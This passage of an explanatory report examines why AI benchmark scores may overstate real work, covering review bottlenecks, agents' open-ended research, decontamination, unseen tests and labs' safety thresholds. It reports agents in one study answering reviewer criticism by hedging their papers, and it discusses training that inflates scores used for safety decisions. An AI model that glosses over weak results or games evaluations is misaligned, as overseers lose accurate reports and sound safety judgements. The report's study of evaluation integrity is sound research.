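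The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which finished software needs both code and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. A single stage of such a model looks like this:

Y = (aX<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)H<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

- Y is the stage's output, X is the work arriving from the stage before, and H is human effort.
- a is the weight on the arriving work.
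- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Suppose code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%, because people still have to review and release it.

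Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or customers hadn't found them yet. The study doesn't establish which, and it doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

An earlier study found a similar contrast. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

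A bottleneck in human review would limit the economic effect of even a model whose scores reflected its real ability. The training mix would still matter, because reviewers need less time for code they can trust. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench repairs that pass the automated tests. Training models to write code that maintainers accept might remove some of the bottleneck.

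### Research without an automatic grader

Agents do much worse at open-ended research than at engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling a language model's personas, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would.

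On a scale of 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing setups, but their research decisions led to the low scores. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both discarded ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

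Repeating the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. But the study is very small, and its graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews, along with agent logs and the paper for the question that had become public, so that others could check their interpretation.

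METR has since reported a similar contrast. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

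Both studies support the idea that benchmarks leave out important work, and both fit a broader version of Sutskever's claim, in which models are weak wherever labs have no good environments. But even a lab that ignored every benchmark would struggle to train research judgement, because it would need a grader that could recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could be that grader. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected the two bad papers in most cases, but the experiment included no good papers, so it didn't test whether the reviewers would recognise one.

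The largest reported gap between benchmark scores and real work is at the labs themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their models succeed at staff members' real tasks. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

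Part of this gap arises because METR based its task times on skilled people who were new to the projects. Naam notes that a specialist might finish as much as ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would leave factors of about three and four to explain. Vague requests and faulty tools could account for some of the rest, although Naam tried to adjust the OpenAI figure for both. Staff may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The gap is still evidence that benchmark results overstate what models can do at work, but it does little to show whether labs' choice of environments is responsible.

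### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, which might not be the case if labs were raising scores mainly through narrow practice. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank them identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, such as mathematics and coding.

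Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain differences across many scores. It found one large dimension, which Epoch interprets as general capability, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second, which Epoch named after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at tasks requiring many actions but worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic reportedly concentrates on coding, so if a lab's choice of environments affects its scores, one would expect the effect to appear in this second dimension. Any such effect is small compared with that of general capability.

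This is the best evidence against a simple version of Sutskever's claim, but it has limits. Epoch AI warns that comparisons over long periods raise the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost everything. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. Researchers disagree on the number of dimensions too, and the *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found a single general factor while another found three. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model could therefore have a high general score and still lack abilities that none of the benchmarks test.

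A common factor could also come from training on many benchmark-like domains at once. Suppose one lab builds 10,000 training tasks modeled on each of ten benchmarks, and a richer lab builds 20,000 for each. The richer lab's model will probably score higher on all ten, so the scores will be strongly correlated, even if neither model has improved at anything else. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related point that benchmarks and models influence each other's development, so when two measures of progress speed up together, the cause may be a flaw they share.

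But training on many domains may also produce some general ability. In Apple's pretraining experiments, text chosen to suit many benchmarks also improved scores on held-out benchmarks. The common factor in benchmark scores therefore makes it unlikely that labs are raising one score at a time, but it can't show whether models have gained broad ability or have been prepared for a wide range of benchmarks.

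### New tests and paying customers

A benchmark's first results are useful because no lab can have practised on its items. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark launched in June in which models must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56% within weeks. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games is harder to interpret, because labs had known the format for months by then.

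METR tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem where people are still making progress. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per attempt. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that the human labour for such gains would cost about $2,500 per percentage point.

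These results show that models have improved at work that didn't exist in that form when labs trained them. But a program can check all of this work, by running the rebuilt software or timing the training. This progress is consistent with Sutskever's claim. He would expect smaller gains where labs have few environments, and the results of the research judgement tests fit that.

Growth in paid use is evidence that customers find the models valuable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. They also cite a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. However, the company was under orders to use AI, and its spending rose more than ten times as fast as its number of pull requests. Customers can also get good value from a model that is worse than its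 scores suggest. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please! in May, argued that even a record result for autonomy wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

### Why the causes can't be separated yet

None of these studies varied what the models were trained on. METR varied whether developers could use AI, while two studies, one by He and colleagues and one by Demirer and colleagues, compared people before and after they adopted it. Kirgis and colleagues tested finished models from two companies. Measuring the effect of environment choice would require comparing models that differed only in their RL tasks, but labs don't sell such models or publish such comparisons.

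Comparing models on the market can't fill this gap, because a new model usually changes in size, pretraining and training method as well. He and colleagues couldn't even isolate the effect of a new model on the company's output. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month when none of the three Claude models in their analysis came out, they found an "effect" as large as for the real releases. METR (2026) warns more generally that data from everyday use, though plentiful and drawn from many kinds of work, doesn't cover a random sample of people or tasks.

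Even with perfect data, it might not be possible to assign each cause a fixed share of the gap, because the causes interact. Suppose that better environments would let AI triple the amount of code a team writes rather than double it. If nothing else limited the team, its output would rise from twice to three times the original level. With the review bottleneck in the earlier example, output would rise only from 21% to 24% above the original level. The same improvement in training would then seem to matter a lot or very little, depending on how many reviewers the team had.

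Review clearly limits how much software people finish, and models clearly do worse when their work can't be checked automatically. Benchmark-led training probably widens the gap between scores and real work, since small experiments show that it can inflate scores, but no field study shows that it is the main cause.

### What has changed since November 2025

Sutskever's example of a model that fixed one bug by bringing back another no longer represents the best agents well. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose most steeply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and reached about 90% by April. The agents in the research experiment ran for days and repaired most technical problems themselves. Their worst mistakes were making poor choices about what to test, failing to recognise weak results and sticking with bad ideas.

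Labs have also begun to publish evidence from their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly success rates for real internal tasks, and it updated them in November. Google published similar figures for one period. Anthropic let METR examine internal data, but Naam says Anthropic required METR to redact the most important evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of it.

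If AI is speeding up research that much, its effect inside at least one company is no longer far behind its scores. But a capability index presumably depends on benchmarks too. If Anthropic's training has moved closer to those benchmarks, some of the acceleration could come from inflated scores.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often rely on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to each model's results and can use it to find the horizon for any other success rate. In METR (2026)'s notation, simplified here, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is

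t = h(1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is three hours.

Suppose practice on similar tasks doubles the model's odds of success at every length, so that a 50% chance becomes 67%. With β equal to 1, the measured horizon also doubles. If horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier data suggested, a forecast based on the inflated figure would predict each horizon four months too early. The measured rate of progress would still be right, as long as horizons were always inflated by the same factor.

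Inflation that grows over time would distort the trend more. If the real horizon doubles every six months, it becomes four times as long in a year. If inflation also doubles each year, the measured horizon becomes eight times as long and appears to double every four months. After three years, the real horizon would have grown 64-fold and the measured one 512-fold.

These rates are invented, and METR has never claimed that its horizons describe all work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most real work. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't already know the project. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) adds that a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work independently, since models usually finish tasks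 much faster than people.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences that METR listed in its original study. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He points out that no model in that study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the longer tasks. Those models are now old, and METR found that success was rising at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. If that is still true, forecasts based on the cleaner tasks give the right rate of progress but too early a date for success on messier work. If training since then has favoured the cleaner tasks, the forecast rate is wrong as well.

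The measurements are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Intervals this wide would hide a doubling of the horizon caused by practice.

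### Safety thresholds

Labs' safety policies set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a lab has to add safeguards or restrict a model. If a policy set a threshold at a horizon of 40 hours, Opus 4.6's interval would include values on both sides of it. Inflated scores could make a lab add safeguards earlier than necessary, which costs money and delays useful products. A lab could also make the more dangerous mistake of dismissing a real threat, by attributing high scores to practice and pointing to disappointing results in ordinary work.

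Whether disappointing results are reassuring depends on the threat. A hacker can check automatically whether an attack worked, so RL might make a model very good at attacks while it remains bad at vague office tasks. For automated AI research, Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended and how much is improving a fixed measure. If most of it is improving a fixed measure, a model that can't write an acceptable conference paper could still greatly speed up the development of its successors.

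## Safeguards against training to the benchmark

To decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, a lab needs to know how much of the model's score comes from training to the benchmark. Developers can remove test items from the training data, avoid looking at some of their own test results, or use tests that are closer to real work. Most of these methods work better against copied test items than against training environments that resemble the benchmark.

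### Removing test items from the training data

Decontamination means comparing the training data with a benchmark and removing whatever matches. The simplest method is to remove identical text. Developers can also match more loosely, by removing text that shares long stretches of wording with the benchmark, or by comparing embeddings of the two texts and removing anything above a chosen similarity. They can also have a language model judge whether the two problems in each suspicious pair are the same.

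In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared such rules on 16 public collections of RL mathematics problems (about 1.67 million items in total) and six mathematics benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled a sample of pairs without knowing what any rule had decided. The percentages below come from three collections that Xin held out from the search for a good similarity threshold.

| Rule | Items removed from all 16 collections | Flagged pairs that really overlapped | Real overlaps that the rule flagged |
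|---|---|---|---|
| Identical or nearly identical text | 82 | 100% | 7% |
| The same, or long stretches of shared wording | 1,021 | 70% | 30% |
| Either of these, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 1,491 | 82% | 63% |
| Either of these, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% |
| Mainly a language model's judgement | 1,314 | 98% | 98% |

The language model did best, though the last column counts only overlaps among pairs that an earlier search had picked out. Of 59 sampled items that the loosest rule would remove, 52 were different problems from the benchmark items they resembled. The rule would remove less than 1% of the data, however, so a lab with plenty of problems might accept these mistakes.

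Xin counts a problem as different, and therefore legitimate, if it shares a test item's template but has different numbers and a different answer. That is reasonable in a check for copying, but it means a filter could get a perfect result in this study and still leave in thousands of close variations on the benchmark.

RL environments are even harder to filter. If a lab trains on the date bug to prepare for SWE-bench Verified, a filter won't catch it, because the benchmark doesn't contain that bug. The lab could remove every bug-fixing task with a test suite, but then its model would get no practice at a skill customers want. Decontamination can't solve this problem, because the training task is legitimate.

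Filters seem much less effective when overlap is defined more broadly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for *semantic duplicates*, items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a competitive programming benchmark. When they recreated the filters that several developers had described, none removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

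Olmo 3's RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this. A search for identical text should have found these copies, so preventing contamination depends on more than a filter's theoretical accuracy.

Removing duplicates of individual items may not be enough, because training on duplicates of some items can raise scores on the rest of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%. The score on a related test stayed flat, but the model was close to guessing on that test, so this is weak evidence that the training had no effect beyond MuSR. In the MBPP experiment, accuracy on a second coding benchmark rose from 55% to 67%. All of this training was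 supervised, so RL might produce larger or smaller gains.

Decontamination can also change scores for reasons unrelated to memorised answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues compared models midtrained on the original data with models midtrained on decontaminated data. Scores on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, were lower after decontamination. But the process had also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples, so the model lost legitimate practice as well. The GSM8K score was higher after decontamination, even though the original data contained the whole benchmark. A likely reason is that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

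### Tests that developers don't look at

A more direct check is to choose some benchmarks at the start and ignore the results on them until the model is finished. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2024 with Tülu 3, the project that gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *development* benchmarks, which guided the team's decisions, from *unseen* benchmarks. The team never looked at its own scores on the unseen benchmarks while it was still making decisions, so those benchmarks didn't have to be secret.

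The table shows how scores changed between the supervised stage and the finished model with 70 billion parameters.

| Skill | Development test | Change, in points | Unseen test | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +4.2 | GPQA | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | −0.7 | AGIEval | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +9.3 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.1 |
| Coding | HumanEval | −0.5 | BigCodeBench | +9.4 |
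| Following instructions | IFEval | +1.1 | IFEval-OOD | +1.0 |

On average, the unseen scores rose slightly more than the development scores, which is good evidence that the training as a whole was useful. Mathematics was the exception. Lambert and colleagues think this was mostly because of the answer format. The model had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires, and kept using it on the unseen test, which interfered with both the reasoning and the automatic scoring.

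They also tested what particular training data contributed. IFEval, the development test, checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of precise instruction. The team wrote IFEval-OOD, with 52 new kinds, as the unseen test. When they left one group of synthetic data out of the smaller model's supervised training, its IFEval score dropped from 72.8% to 53.6%, while its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%. If the team had looked only at IFEval, it would have concluded that the data made the model much better at following instructions.

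An unseen test loses its value once a team changes the model in response to the result, so each new project needs tests that haven't influenced its decisions. A test also works only for the team that didn't use it during development, because rivals may have used it for theirs. Tülu 3 had no unseen safety test.

The institute has continued the practice. To test Olmo 3 on long documents, the team used a benchmark called RULER during development and kept another, HELMET, for the final check. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, mainly in their easier parts. With documents of about 8,000 tokens, the larger Olmo 3 model and Qwen2.5 scored nearly the same on RULER, but Qwen2.5 led by 5.5 points on HELMET. With documents eight times as long, Olmo 3 was slightly ahead on HELMET, so the results don't consistently suggest that the team had overfitted to RULER.

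*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, labels its tests in more detail. It records whether each test influenced the design of the training data, the choice of a version or training mix, or neither. The developers kept one set of 100 prompts sealed until they had frozen the model. Until then, their code repository held only hashes of the prompts, digital fingerprints that don't reveal the text.

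### The cost of a small private test

Keeping a test private stops developers from copying its items, but good private tasks are expensive, so the sets tend to be small. ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets, for example, have 120 puzzles each. If a model has a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25 / 120), or about 4.6 points. If two models attempt independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 6.5 points. For 95% confidence that one model is better, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that amount, or about 12.7 points.

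Detecting a difference of 3 points in this way would take about 2,100 tasks for each model. At $2,000 per task, Mercor's price for legal work, 2,100 tasks would cost $4.2 million, compared with $240,000 for 120.

Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. Suppose the models get different results on 24 of the 120 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then about √24 / 120, or 4.1 points, and a difference of about 8 points is enough to be statistically significant. Many of the improvements that developers announce are still smaller than that.

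Keeping test tasks secret also doesn't prevent training on similar ones, as ARC-AGI's designers found, and the public has to trust that the hidden tasks are fair.

### Renewed and altered tests

A benchmark that gets new items every few months gives models less time to learn the old ones. OpenAI's test on security flaws from the summer of 2026 used this approach. New items from the same source are still a poor way to detect benchmark-adjacent training. Updates also make progress harder to track. If a score falls from 60% to 50% after an update, the new tasks may be harder. Testing older models on the new version can show whether they are, but adds to the cost.

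Altering a known task can reveal whether a model depends on details that shouldn't matter. A tester could rename the functions in the date library, or move the bug from 29 February to the year 2100, which isn't a leap year. If the model repairs the original but not the altered version, it may have remembered a fix or learned too narrow a pattern. Moving the blocks on the simulated robot table exposed such a weakness.

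The altered task has to be about as hard as the original, or a lower score could reflect the extra difficulty. IFEval-OOD's new instructions may be harder than IFEval's, so the large difference between a model's scores on them may not all be due to overfitting. Comparing models trained with and without particular data, as the Tülu 3 team did, avoids this problem. Labs can also generate altered tasks for training, and after enough of this training the changes are no longer new to the model.

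### Tests drawn from real work

Another approach is to build the test from work that people do in their jobs. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. In the first results, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's on 47.6% of tasks. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, according to Kourabi and Patel.

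GDPval covers 44 occupations, so it is harder to train for than a benchmark with one kind of puzzle. But OpenAI has published the prompts and files for 220 of its tasks, and labs already hire the same sort of experts who wrote them to write training tasks. A lab could order 10,000 new tasks in GDPval's format, and decontamination would remove none of them because they wouldn't be copies of the benchmark's tasks. Presentation also affects the results. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points without training, mainly by telling it to check its documents for errors and bad formatting.

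GDPval also leaves out some of the hardest parts of office work. The prompt includes all the context the model needs, and the model makes one attempt without asking questions. The benchmark excludes tasks that require proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Grading also takes a lot of time. With three responses per task and three graders per response, one model needs 1,980 comparisons on the 220 published tasks, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI's automated grader is cheaper and agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

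The coding company Cursor draws the tasks in its benchmark, CursorBench, from its own product. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that the company traces finished code back to the request that led an AI agent to write it. The request becomes the prompt, and the code serves as a reference solution. Many tasks come from private code, and the company refreshes the set every few months. It warns that scores from different versions aren't comparable.

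The requests are deliberately short and vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article, describes one task that consists of an error report and the word "fix" and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program. A model trained only on detailed bug reports might do badly on both.

Cursor also runs controlled experiments with customers to catch changes that score well with a grader but make the product worse to use. These experiments are the most direct safeguard because they measure customers' actual work. Jain writes that CursorBench rankings match the live results better than public benchmarks do. However, this is Cursor's own claim, and the CursorBench tasks come from its engineers, who may not be typical customers. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard instead of running the test itself.

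Tests built from real use can still favour a model trained in the same setting, as Cursor's Composer 1 was. A rival model could score lower on CursorBench only because it had never used Cursor's tools. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests from developers' sessions with OpenClaw agents, so a lab could at least check whether an improvement in one product also appears in another.

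### Rules for labs and suppliers

A lab could keep the people who write its tests apart from those who build or buy environments. The environment team would learn the overall score but not which tasks the model failed, so it couldn't, for example, respond to failures on time zones by ordering 500 tasks about them. It could still try many mixes of environments and keep the one with the highest score, so the lab would also have to limit how often the team sees the scores. The Tülu 3 team did part of this by designing its unseen tests separately from its development tests.

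Labs could also refuse to buy training tasks from a company that runs a benchmark in the same field, or require the company to use separate staff for each. This could exclude some of the best suppliers, since writing training tasks and running benchmarks take similar skills. The labs that largely stopped using Scale AI did so to protect their secrets rather than to make tests fairer. According to Kourabi and Patel, Scale still produces evaluations and has kept some of its data contracts.

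Disclosure would be easier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Olmo model, calls on developers to declare which tests they used during development and which they held out. A lab could do this without revealing any of its training tasks. Readers could then give more weight to the scores on held-out tests, though they would have to trust the lab's declaration.

Developers who disclose more also make their mistakes easier to find. Spiesberger and colleagues, who could search Olmo 3's data only because its developers had published it, warn readers not to assume that Olmo is unusually contaminated. If readers punish open developers for problems that closed ones can hide, developers will have less reason to be open.

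An outside evaluator with access to the training mix could check a lab's declaration by counting the environments that resemble each benchmark, searching for copied items, and writing new tests in areas where the lab has done little training. Suppliers' contracts and trade secrets would probably prevent the evaluator from publishing most details, but a short statement about each reported benchmark would still help.

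As of late 2026, the clearest examples of these measures come from open developers. No leading closed lab appears to have published a list of the benchmarks that guided its choice of RL environments, a rule that separates test authors from environment teams, or a restriction on suppliers that both write tests and build environments. No standards body appears to require these measures either. Anthropic has let METR examine some internal data, with redactions, but there is no public account of an outside evaluator comparing a lab's full training mix with the benchmarks it reports. Labs may have undisclosed internal rules.

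### When training toward a test is right

If a test covers a job well, training a model to pass it also trains the model to do the job. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their concerns. Developers might not need a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks if they can train it on every common task. Tülu 3 offers some support for this view. Its developers chose benchmarks for each skill and built training data to improve the scores, and the average score on the unseen tests also rose.

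The objection depends on the claim that the test covers the job. A lab can't establish that from a high score on the test, so it has to check the model on work that the test left out. For example, it could train on tasks from 30 of GDPval's 44 occupations and test the model on the other 14. If the win rate rises by 20 points in the first group and 18 in the second, the model has probably learned skills that many office jobs share. If the second group's rate rises by only 3 points, the lab may need new environments for every occupation it wants to cover.

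Even a good result would apply only to work in GDPval's format. The lab would also have to test the model on work that GDPval excludes, such as a project where the client forgets to mention a deadline and a colleague has half the files.

How much training to the benchmark matters depends on what the score is for. An accounting firm that wants a model to prepare tax returns can test it on last year's returns, and it doesn't matter if the model practised on 10,000 similar ones. A lab that uses a score to judge whether a model is dangerous has a harder problem, because it can't list in advance everything that people might use the model to do.
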